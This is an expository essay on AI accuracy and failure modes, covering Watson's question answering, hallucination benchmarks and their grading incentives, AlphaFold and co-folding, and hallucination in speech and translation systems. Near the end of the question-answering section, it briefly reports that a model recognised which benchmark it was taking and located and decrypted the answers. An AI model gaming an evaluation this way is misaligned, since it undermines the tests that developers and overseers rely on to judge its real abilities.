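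Finally, a model trained on old questions with known answers turned each candidate's scores into a confidence. *Is Jeopardy! in Mathematicians?* (Ken, 2011), an account of a talk by Ferrucci, reports confidences of 14% for Toronto, 11% for Chicago and 10% for Omaha. When IBM reworded the clue to begin "This US city's largest airport", Chicago rose to 32% and Toronto to 28%. A human player would already have known from the category that the city was in the US, but adding this to the clue changed the top answer, and Toronto, a Canadian city, still came a close second.

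Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue. It buzzed only when its confidence was high enough for the state of the game, and it had already passed on a clue about Voldemort's victims because its top answer, Harry Potter, had only 37% confidence. In the final round, every player must answer. Watson bet only $947 of its $36,681, so the mistake cost it little.

### What Watson could do and what it cost to move

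In tests on unseen clues, Watson got about 85% of its answers right when it answered 70% of the clues. Past Jeopardy! winners answered 40 to 50% of the clues and got 85 to 95% of those right, although they also had to beat two opponents to the buzzer. A single processor needed two hours per question, so IBM spread the work over about 2,500 processors to answer in three to five seconds.

Watson handled much odder wording than PIQUANT could, but it still often got the type of answer wrong. It answered "Picasso" when a clue asked for an art period. In a category called "Name the Decade", none of its top three candidates for one clue was a decade. The New Atlantis also lists a clue whose answer was "eavesdropping", for which Watson gave "eavesdropper" with 79% confidence.

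Watson had to be adapted to answer other kinds of questions well. In 2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon University tested it on TREC questions, which are simpler than *Jeopardy!* clues. Its accuracy was about 35%, compared with more than 50% on the clues. The team spent a few weeks adding components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions, which raised accuracy above 60%. By 2010, Watson answered 51% of TREC questions correctly without this adaptation and 67% with it. This was an improvement over the older systems, but Watson was still much less accurate on these simpler questions without adaptation.

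Watson's parts also depended heavily on the game *Jeopardy!* itself. *Empirical Methods in an Open Domain Question Answering System* (Gallagher, 2015) describes an open-source imitation of Watson whose first guess was right for 41% of clues. The imitation needed a component for anagrams because the answer to a clue is sometimes an anagram of a word in it.

Medicine was very different from Jeopardy!, but IBM announced medical versions of Watson soon after the match. One of them, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the recommendations came exclusively from training by people, who laboriously entered how doctors should treat patients with particular characteristics. MYCIN's makers had supplied its knowledge in a similar way in the 1970s.

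Dark Daily, citing IEEE Spectrum, says the Watson system at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas could not extract insights from new medical literature by itself, or get information from patients' electronic records as the researchers had expected. A *Jeopardy!* answer is usually a name that appears in some passage, and there are tens of thousands of old clues with correct answers to train on. Neither is true when the question is which treatment is best for a patient with several illnesses. IBM sold most of its Watson Health business in 2022.

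### Retrieval, memory and both together

Researchers replaced most of DeepQA's stages with a retriever and a reader. Chen, Fisch, Weston and Bordes described one such system, DrQA, in 2017. Its retriever picked five Wikipedia articles by matching weighted words between the question and each article. Its reader, a neural network, gave each word a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it, and the system returned the stretch of text whose start and end probabilities had the highest product. The reader learned from questions whose answers people had marked in a passage, so nobody had to list types of answer.

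Word matching was still a weakness. In 2020 Karpukhin and colleagues replaced it with Dense Passage Retrieval, which matches questions with passages much as CLIP matches images with captions. The similarity of question q and passage p is

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

where E_Q and E_P are the networks that encode questions and passages, and the dot means multiplying their two lists number by number and adding the results. Their example is a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage with the answer calls him a "villain", so word matching has little to go on, but the two networks can place the phrases close together. On real questions typed into Google, the best 20 passages contained the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for word matching.

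Large language models can also answer questions without retrieval, because their weights store much of what was in their training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had no clue parser, databases or scorers, but it got 71.2% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with some examples in its prompt.

The same year, Lewis and colleagues joined a retriever to a model that writes answers and called this retrieval-augmented generation. The probability of answer y to question x is a sum over the retrieved passages z:

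P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the model would write "Chicago" with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.2 after reading the second. The overall probability of "Chicago" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Current assistants combine retrieval and generation more loosely. The model writes a search query, reads the results, and can search again before it answers.

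### Right, wrong and unanswered

An accuracy score treats wrong answers and refusals to answer alike, though the difference matters a great deal to users. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, reports them separately. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer, and OpenAI kept only questions that one of its models had got wrong at least once in four tries. AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives zero if the model declines to answer.

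| System | Questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, 2010 | *Jeopardy!* clues | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | SimpleQA | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | SimpleQA | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| o4-mini, 2025 | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, 2025 | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | AA-Omniscience | 53% | 41% | 6% |

The language models answered from memory in these tests, without searching. Their results can't be compared directly with Watson's, because IBM had tuned Watson for the kind of questions it faced, while OpenAI had chosen the SimpleQA questions to be hard for models like these. But the last column shows a difference in design. Watson declined nearly a third of its questions, while GPT-4o and o4-mini attempted nearly all of theirs, including hundreds they would probably get wrong.

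Developers have since replaced all of these models. In at least one model line, knowledge has improved faster than the ability to avoid answering wrongly when the right answer isn't known. On SimpleQA Verified, Google DeepMind's cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, Google reported a score of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On AA-Omniscience, when Gemini 3 Pro didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time.

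Searching the web can greatly improve a model's accuracy on facts that are hard to remember. OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) has 1,266 questions whose answers are difficult to find but easy to check, and many combine clues from several unrelated pages. People who tried the questions without AI help gave up on about 71% of them after two hours. GPT-4o got 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with simple browsing. Deep Research, an OpenAI system trained to search repeatedly, got 51.5%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

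### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang give a two-part explanation. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A model that gave high probability only to true statements could also be used to judge which statements are true, so if judging is hard, generating must be hard too. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of generated errors is at least about twice the rate of judging errors, minus some small corrections.

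"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example of arbitrary facts, because nothing else about a person predicts the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained purely to imitate that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This argument doesn't explain errors about facts that follow a pattern or that the text repeats often.

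The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so a developer who wants a high score should train it to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. With probability p of being right, the expected score is

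p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should decline.

*Jeopardy!* deducts as much for a wrong response as it awards for a right one. Leaving aside the effect of the other players, a contestant therefore gains on average only by answering when the chance of being right is above 50%. This gave IBM a good reason to spend years improving how Watson estimated its confidence, while the makers of language models mostly competed on tests that didn't reward such estimates.

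Results from two OpenAI models in the table support the second part of the argument. GPT-5-thinking-mini's share of right answers was 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower, so a language model can learn to decline to answer. OpenAI also reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely on a multiple-choice test after pretraining, and less closely after later training. The models differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of grading.

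In a reply in *The Conversation*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepted much of the analysis but doubted that companies would act on it. He argued that users would soon go elsewhere if ChatGPT said it didn't know the answer to 30% of questions, and that measuring uncertainty well takes extra computing that is hard to justify for a cheap consumer product. This commercial argument has less force for medicine or finance, where an error costs more than the computing.

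Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no computable language model can answer every possible question correctly. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system can avoid errors by declining to answer when it is uncertain. They are right, but their reply assumes that the system's confidence is reliable on unfamiliar questions. Watson learned to estimate its confidence from thousands of old clues that closely resembled the new ones. A general assistant has no comparable set of questions to learn from, because people ask it about everything.

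### Questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about current events, which require a system to find and judge recent sources. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the questions in 14 languages and rated about 3,000 answers.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults in 31% of answers, such as missing citations or links that didn't support the claim. 20% had significant accuracy problems, and some answers still named Francis as pope after his death. Gemini did much worse than the other assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing. The assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions.

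The 45% can include accurate answers that were poorly sourced, so it is not an error rate. The raters also worked for news organisations that lose readers to these products, and they knew which assistant had written each answer. Even so, 20% is high for questions the assistants could look up. A smaller BBC test in December 2024 found significant problems in 51% of answers, so the assistants may have improved, although the two tests used different questions and raters.

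Retrieval prevents some of the errors a language model makes when it answers from memory, but it introduces errors in how the model uses sources. An assistant can treat an old article as current, or find the right article and attribute to it a claim that isn't there.

### Whether the old brittleness has gone

A current model's answer to the "U.S. Cities" clue would be poor evidence of progress, because the clue and its answer have been widely available online since 2011. New questions, such as those OpenAI's writers produced for BrowseComp in 2025, are better evidence. A system that often mistook a city for a country or ignored half of a clue could hardly answer 84% of the BrowseComp questions correctly. Current systems therefore handle indirect wording, types of answer and facts from separate subjects much better than PIQUANT and Watson did, and nobody had to write a new component for each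 kind of question.

It is harder to measure how much accuracy falls on less familiar subjects. There is no agreed in-distribution test for models trained on much of the web, and how well they recall a fact depends partly on how often it appears in that text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% on one set of short questions and 53% on another, but the gap can't be attributed to distribution shift because the second set is more specialised and would be harder for people too.

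These systems recall facts much better than people do, and the BrowseComp results suggest that the best systems also search more successfully than a person who has two hours to look. People are better at noticing when they can't answer a question. Jennings, for example, answered 62% of the clues in his winning games, and 92% of his answers were right.

Any of these scores may partly reflect tuning to the test. Watson's team had studied thousands of old clues, and language models may have seen benchmark questions in their training text. More recently, models that can search the web have also been able to look up the answers during a test. Anthropic found that on two BrowseComp questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which benchmark it was taking, then located and decrypted the answers. This barely changed its overall score, but a benchmark for web search becomes less reliable once its answers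 are available online.

The new failure with large language models is a wrong answer that looks right. Viewers saw Watson's wrong answer as "What is Toronto?????", with five question marks to indicate low confidence. When a language model gets a date wrong, it usually gives a plausible one in a well-formed sentence, and a reader who doesn't already know the correct date can't tell from the answer that it is wrong.

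## Protein structure prediction from templates and fragments to AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. In a cell, most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, the example in Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, which lets muscle store and release oxygen. A structure prediction program takes the string of letters and returns the 3D position of each atom, usually excluding hydrogen.

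Laboratories can measure a protein's structure, for instance by scattering X-rays off crystals of the protein, but the work can take years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2, reports that about 100,000 proteins had measured structures, while billions had known sequences. Before AlphaFold 2, experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

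### A blind test every two years

Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) explains that the organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. Before CASP, researchers mostly tested their methods on published structures, and *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this can bias predictions toward the known answer even when people are careful.

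The main score is GDT_TS, the global distance test. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and computes

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1 ångström (Å) of its measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If the four percentages are 35, 60, 80 and 95, the score is 67.5. Scores around 20 mean a largely random model, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

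Researchers also report the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a kind of average distance in which large errors count heavily. If a model has 90% of a protein exactly right and the other 10% out of place by 20 Å, its GDT_TS is 90, but its RMSD is √(0.1 × 20²), or about 6.3 Å, which looks like a failure.

### Copying a relative or assembling fragments

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor usually keep the same overall shape, or fold, even after most of their amino acids have changed. Template methods relied on this by searching the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, for a relative of the new protein. They aligned the two sequences, copied the backbone where the sequences matched, and rebuilt the parts that differed. Better search tools found more distant relatives, but the methods still couldn't work when no relative's structure had been measured.

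Fragment assembly was the main alternative. It worked roughly like this:

1. For each short stretch of the sequence, perhaps nine amino acids, the program collected pieces of known structures with similar letters.
2. It started from a stretched-out chain, picked a stretch at random and bent it to match one of the pieces.
3. An energy function scored the new shape. It rewarded features of real proteins, such as oily amino acids packed inside, and penalised overlapping atoms.
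4. The program kept the new shape if the energy fell. If the energy rose by ΔE, it kept the shape with probability exp(−ΔE/T), where T is a setting. With T = 1 and a rise of 2, that is about 14%. Accepting some worse shapes helped the search out of dead ends.
5. It repeated this many thousands of times and chose among the shapes with the lowest energy.

Even with three possible positions for each amino acid, a chain of 100 has 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so the search could miss the right one. The energy function was also approximate and could score a wrong shape above the right one. Methods based on physics had some impressive successes on small proteins but did not scale to larger ones. From the mid-1990s to 2016, accuracy improved slowly while difficult proteins "remained intractable", as *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* puts it. A program could model one protein well and fail on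 the next because no laboratory had measured the structure of a related protein.

A further clue came from evolution. If two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein, a mutation that reverses one charge weakens the fold unless a second mutation reverses the other. Across thousands of related sequences, the amino acids at these two positions therefore tend to change together, even if the positions are far apart in the chain.

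The first AlphaFold used a neural network to predict distances from such patterns, and a separate program built a structure from those distances. It won CASP in 2018, which according to CASP was the first year in which most folds were predicted correctly.

### AlphaFold 2 step by step

For 2020, DeepMind built a different system, which it trained as a single network from the aligned sequences to the atoms.

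1. **Alignment.** Standard search tools find related sequences and stack them in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the protein. The system can also use a few measured structures of relatives, if there are any.
2. **Pair representation.** A second table has an entry for every pair of positions, so a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers that describes how the two amino acids relate to each other.
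3. **Attention blocks.** A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, updates both tables. Attention relates the entries of the alignment to one another. Each block also multiplies pairs of columns together and sums over the sequences, which passes correlated changes to the pair table. The pair table in turn influences attention in the alignment.
4. **Structure module.** Each amino acid starts as a free-floating body at the same point, with its own position and rotation. The module repeatedly moves and turns these bodies and adds the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. Neighbours in the chain don't have to stay joined during this process, so every part of the protein can improve at once.
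5. **Recycling.** The network feeds its output back in as input and runs again, for four passes in all.
6. **Confidence score.** A small network predicts, for each amino acid, how accurate its surroundings are on a scale from 0 to 100. This score is called pLDDT.

The pair table could describe an impossible shape. If amino acids i and k are 5 Å apart, and k and j are 6 Å apart, then i and j can't be more than 11 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for i and j from every triangle that contains them. Leaving out some details, one of these updates is

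zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Σₖ aᵢₖ ⊙ bⱼₖ

where zᵢⱼ is the entry for the pair, a and b are learned transformations of the other two sides of the triangle, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. The formula doesn't enforce the limit of 11 Å, but it gives the network the information it needs to learn it.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by April 2018. It then used a trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of measured structures and the high-confidence predictions.

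Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that many contributed to its accuracy. Recycling and the extra training on predicted structures helped considerably. The network was highly accurate with either of the Evoformer's two kinds of triangle update, and more accurate with both. A final clean-up with a conventional physics program removed impossible bond angles but did not improve accuracy.

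Prediction accuracy could depend heavily on the supply of related sequences. Removing one large sequence database lowered the average score by 0.4 GDT points and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

### The record before and after 2020

AlphaFold 2's median backbone error at CASP in 2020, excluding the worst 5% of each structure, was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that the median GDT_TS of the best predictions exceeded 90 that year and has risen only slightly since. They think most predictions are now as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows. The best predictions in 2024 had no incorrect folds,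 according to Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*.

CASP gives protein structure prediction the cleanest before-and-after record of the five capabilities. Teams could not train on the answers, because nobody had published them. The answers are physical measurements, so they don't depend on raters as translation scores do, and CASP has used the GDT_TS score since the 1990s. The proteins change each round, so small differences between years mean little, but that can't explain a threefold difference in error between two systems on the same proteins.

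Proteins in a blind test may still resemble known structures, so CASP has a category called free modelling for proteins with no detectable relative among them. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 newer chains, leaving out any that closely resembled a training structure. The median error was 1.46 Å over whole chains, a stricter measure than the CASP figure, which covers separate domains. AlphaFold 2 also correctly arranged the parts of a CASP protein of 2,180 amino acids that had no relative of known structure.

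### Few relatives, two folds and mutations

AlphaFold 2 doesn't need the known structure of a related protein, but it usually needs the sequences of related proteins. Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment of these sequences contains fewer than about 30, while going beyond about 100 adds little. Yuan and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of sequences in the 2024 round. Kryshtafovych and colleagues saw only a minor effect in that round, but it included very few proteins with small alignments.

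Fold-switching proteins have two stable structures, and AlphaFold often predicts only one. Part of the protein RfaH can be either a bundle of helices or a sheet. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* reports that the evolutionary signals in the alignment supported the sheet, but AlphaFold 2 returned the helices. Even for fold-switching proteins that were probably in the training data, more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold had a success rate of only 35%.

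Newer networks have not solved this. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes CFold, which failed systematically when the second structure was missing from its training data. Apple's SimpleFold, which doesn't use alignments, failed on two fold-switching proteins that AlphaFold-based methods can predict.

Small changes to a sequence can also change the real structure without changing the prediction. In one CASP test in 2024, the laboratory had shortened a viral protein. The loose end folded back and joined a sheet, but most teams predicted that it would stick out as a helix, probably because it does so in the full protein.

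*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared measured structural changes with those predicted by AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 system. The correlation was about 0.75 overall, but for single mutations with large effects, AlphaFold 3 did worse than a baseline that used only the ordinary differences between repeated measurements of the same protein.

*Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, altered 200 proteins much more heavily. AlphaFold 3's predictions stayed the same with up to 40% of the amino acids changed, even by substitutions meant to destabilise the protein. An unchanged prediction can be correct, since natural relatives that differ by 40% usually share a fold. But this is less certain for artificial mutants, because evolution hasn't removed the ones that can't fold. The study's fold-switching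 proteins are stronger evidence of error, because experiments had shown that such changes alter their shape.

ESMFold, a Meta network that works from a single sequence, responded more to the mutations. An earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, does not establish whether ESMFold's altered structures are correct.

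### Adding small molecules

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules that bind to it, including small molecules such as drugs. Researchers call this co-folding. AlphaFold 3 starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step, and Chai-1, Boltz-1 and several other networks work in a similar way. The older method, docking, takes a known protein structure, tries a small molecule in many positions, and scores each one with an approximate energy function.

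On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 Å of their measured position, more than twice the best earlier result. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, then tested whether co-folding networks respond to the forces that hold a molecule in place. They took CDK2, a protein that binds the molecule ATP, and sabotaged the binding site in three ways:

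- They replaced every amino acid there with glycine, which has almost no side chain, so the main contacts with ATP disappeared.
- They replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of dissimilar shape and chemistry.

When glycine replaced the amino acids lining CDK2's ATP pocket, all four networks tested still put ATP in much the same place. With phenylalanine instead, the predictions moved somewhat but remained biased towards the old pocket, and some contained overlapping atoms. CDK2 bound to ATP was in the training data, but three of the four networks gave similar results for a second protein that was not. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the positions it had predicted correctly stayed the same after each kind of change.

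These sites are very different from anything in nature, and the Protein Data Bank contains few examples of molecules failing to bind. A co-folding network also has to put the molecule somewhere, so the only warning that it may not bind is the confidence score, which is a partial warning at best. *Bias in the AlphaFold3 prediction of ligand induced domain motion* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 had lower confidence for molecules that don't bind, but predicted much the same protein motion as for those that do. In the sabotage tests, many unchanged positions still had high confidence.

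Runs N' Poses tests the same networks on natural complexes. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. For each one, they found the most similar training example, requiring the ligand, its position and the pocket all to be similar. All four networks succeeded less often on complexes that were less similar to their training examples.

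The networks usually found the right pocket, and the proteins were often familiar, but the networks had trouble with positions of the molecule they had not seen before. They did better on molecules that occur in many different proteins, which suggests that more varied examples would help. But Boltz-2, which trained on over 25,000 additional structures, did no better than Boltz-1 at the same level of similarity.

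The best evidence that co-folding models work beyond their training data comes from a drug project. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested them on unpublished structures of small molecules bound to Mac1, a part of a coronavirus protein. Of the 551 structures measured, 489 were good enough for testing. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 Å of their measured positions, compared with 53% for Boltz-2 and 40% for a docking program. Accuracy hardly depended on how much a molecule resembled those in the training data.

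I don't think this contradicts Runs N' Poses, because the Mac1 study tested new molecules on a well-studied protein. Up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 structures were public before the training cutoffs, and many of the new molecules share a few common cores. The networks could therefore have learned where molecules sit in this pocket without learning why they bind there. Consistent with this, a loop in the protein had swung open by about 8 Å in 20 of the measured structures, and AlphaFold 3 did not predict the opening in any of them. These networks can still help chemists improve drugs for a well-studied protein, but there is less reason to trust them on an unfamiliar binding site.

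Part of the problem may be the design of the networks. *Boltz-1 as a force field* found that Boltz-1 encodes distances between atoms in a way that makes energies hard to learn, and that simple changes improved this significantly. Different data may also help. IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, relaying a report in *Nature*, says that drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open network, on more than 20,000 of their private structures, and that it then did much better than models trained on public data.

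### Complexes, RNA and the 2026 round

Predictions for complexes of several proteins improved enormously at CASP in 2022, two years after those for single proteins, but complexes remain harder. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy in 2024. Antibodies bound to their targets are especially difficult, probably because the two proteins did not evolve together, so the alignment contains no signal about where they touch. For RNA, which has far fewer known structures, neural networks were no better than older methods, and both did very badly when no related structure was known.

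The 2026 round, CASP17, concentrated on these weak areas. Its organisers told laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably too easy to include. Average scores from 2026 will therefore be a poor guide to how well the methods model ordinary proteins.

The first reported results are rankings. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) say that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first for single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their structures. The rankings don't show whether antibody predictions have become reliable, because the best entry wins even if all the entries are poor.

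### Which failures went and which stayed

Programs no longer fail to predict a single protein's structure just because nobody has measured the structure of a related protein. The evidence for this comes from blind tests and thousands of newer structures, and it is stronger than the evidence for the other four capabilities. The programs still need information about related proteins, but they can now use sequences, which are far more plentiful than structures.

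Researchers have no agreed set of baseline models for calculating effective robustness in protein structure prediction. AlphaFold 3's plain accuracy stays high on new single proteins, but on small molecules it falls as they differ more from the training data, so a single verdict on the model would be misleading.

People can't work out how a protein folds by reading its amino acid sequence, so the useful human comparisons are with laboratory measurements and with experts who use programs. For much of CASP's history, teams that adjusted predictions by hand beat automatic servers, but in 2024 a server had the best overall results for single proteins. Predictions have also become accurate enough to help correct laboratory measurements, and in the same round an assessor used them to suggest improvements to three measured structures.

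AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on newer structures that nobody had chosen for a competition, so tuning to CASP can't explain the gain. The benchmarks for small molecules are less trustworthy because many of their test complexes closely resemble training examples.

Template programs were also insensitive to mutations and would have copied the original protein's structure for a mutant. Users may now expect more, however, because newer systems are so accurate on natural proteins. When an alignment has too few sequences, a low pLDDT often indicates that the prediction is unreliable, but there may be no such warning when a binding site is blocked. A docking program would normally give a poor energy for a molecule forced into a pocket full of phenylalanine, while a co-folding network can return the familiar position with high confidence.

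## Fluent invented output in transcription and translation

A speech recogniser or translation system with an encoder and a decoder sometimes produces a well-formed sentence unrelated to its input. Older systems often made mistakes, but rarely this one. The difference comes from how the decoder chooses words.

### How a decoder invents text

In both tasks, the decoder gives each possible next piece of text a probability that depends on the input and on the text so far. Clear speech or a familiar sentence usually determines which piece comes next. If the input contains little usable evidence, the probabilities depend almost entirely on the text so far, and the decoder continues with whatever was common in its training text. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) describes a neural translation system as a language model of the target language, conditioned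 on the source. Nothing forces such a system to translate the whole source sentence.

In the simplest case, a speech recogniser invents words for audio that contains no speech. Whisper, for example, can transcribe such audio as "Thank you for watching", probably because the phrase is common in video subtitles. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a recogniser receives a clip of room noise and assigns a probability of 0.4 to "Thank", 0.3 to ending the transcript, and 0.3 to all other words combined. It picks "Thank", which makes "you" very likely (0.95), then "for" (0.9), then "watching" (0.95).

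An older recogniser had a language model too, but it also scored how well the sounds of each word fitted the frames of the recording. Four spoken words fit a silent recording very badly, so the recogniser would normally return nothing, or perhaps a stray short word if there was noise.

Whisper can also invent words when a speaker breaks off mid-sentence. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who was scared of the traffic and stopped after "the cars, some". Whisper continued with "some men are homeless". An older recogniser might have garbled the last word, but it would have had no audio left to match with a new clause.

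When a neural translation system invents output, the input is often a kind of text unlike its training data. Müller and colleagues gave a system trained on medical documents the German for "But be subtle about it." It produced "pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". A phrase-based system had to translate or copy every source phrase before it could stop, so its output was more likely to be a jumble of German words and badly ordered English.

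The decoder's tendencies explain what invented text looks like, but hallucination also involves the encoder. In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) found that hallucination often accompanies a deficient encoder and vulnerable attention between encoder and decoder. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the voice AI company Smallest AI, studied two speech recognisers of other designs, one of them a CTC network. Skipping the encoder's last block changed the transcript of nearly every utterance, while skipping a middle block had little effect. They call this loss of connection to the audio a precondition for hallucination, but not a full explanation of it.

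### Statistical and neural translation out of domain

Müller and colleagues trained a phrase-based system and a neural one on German–English medical text, then tested both on software manuals, the Koran, law and film subtitles. The phrase-based system averaged 11.8 BLEU on the unfamiliar text, and the neural one averaged 11.7.

The scores did not reflect a large difference in the kind of error. In a blind test, the lead author judged 100 sentences per domain for adequacy (whether the translation had the right meaning) and fluency. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent.

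| Share of translations | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, medical text | 1% | 2% |
| Hallucinations, unfamiliar text | 4% | 35% |
| Inadequate, unfamiliar text | 57% | 84% |

More than half of the phrase-based translations were inadequate, so Müller and colleagues are too generous when they describe statistical output as mostly adequate but not fluent. They describe neural output as mostly fluent but not adequate. The phrase-based system's errors were easier to notice, however, because its output was less often fluent. On the Koran, only 2% of its translations were fluent, compared with 36% of the neural system's.

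The test was small, and the one annotator also judged 2% of the human translations to be hallucinations, so the 1% and 2% figures on medical text mean very little. The gap between 4% and 35% is far too large to explain that way. It was also possible to translate the unfamiliar text. Training both systems on all five domains raised the neural system's average on those four test sets to 35.4 and the phrase-based system's to 30.1.

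### Defining and counting translation hallucinations

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes hallucinations that appear when someone alters the input from "natural" ones, which appear on unaltered input. Natural hallucinations include detached ones, which are fluent but convey none of the source's meaning, and oscillatory ones, which repeat the same words.

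To count the first sort, they put one common word in front of a sentence that the system could already translate reasonably well. If the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one, they counted it as a hallucination. They suspected that memorised sentences were the most vulnerable, so they trained ten models on different random parts of the same data. A sentence counted as memorised if models translated it much better when it had been in their training data. Of the 100 most memorised sentences, 51 produced a hallucination when some common word was added, compared with 1 of 100 random sentences.

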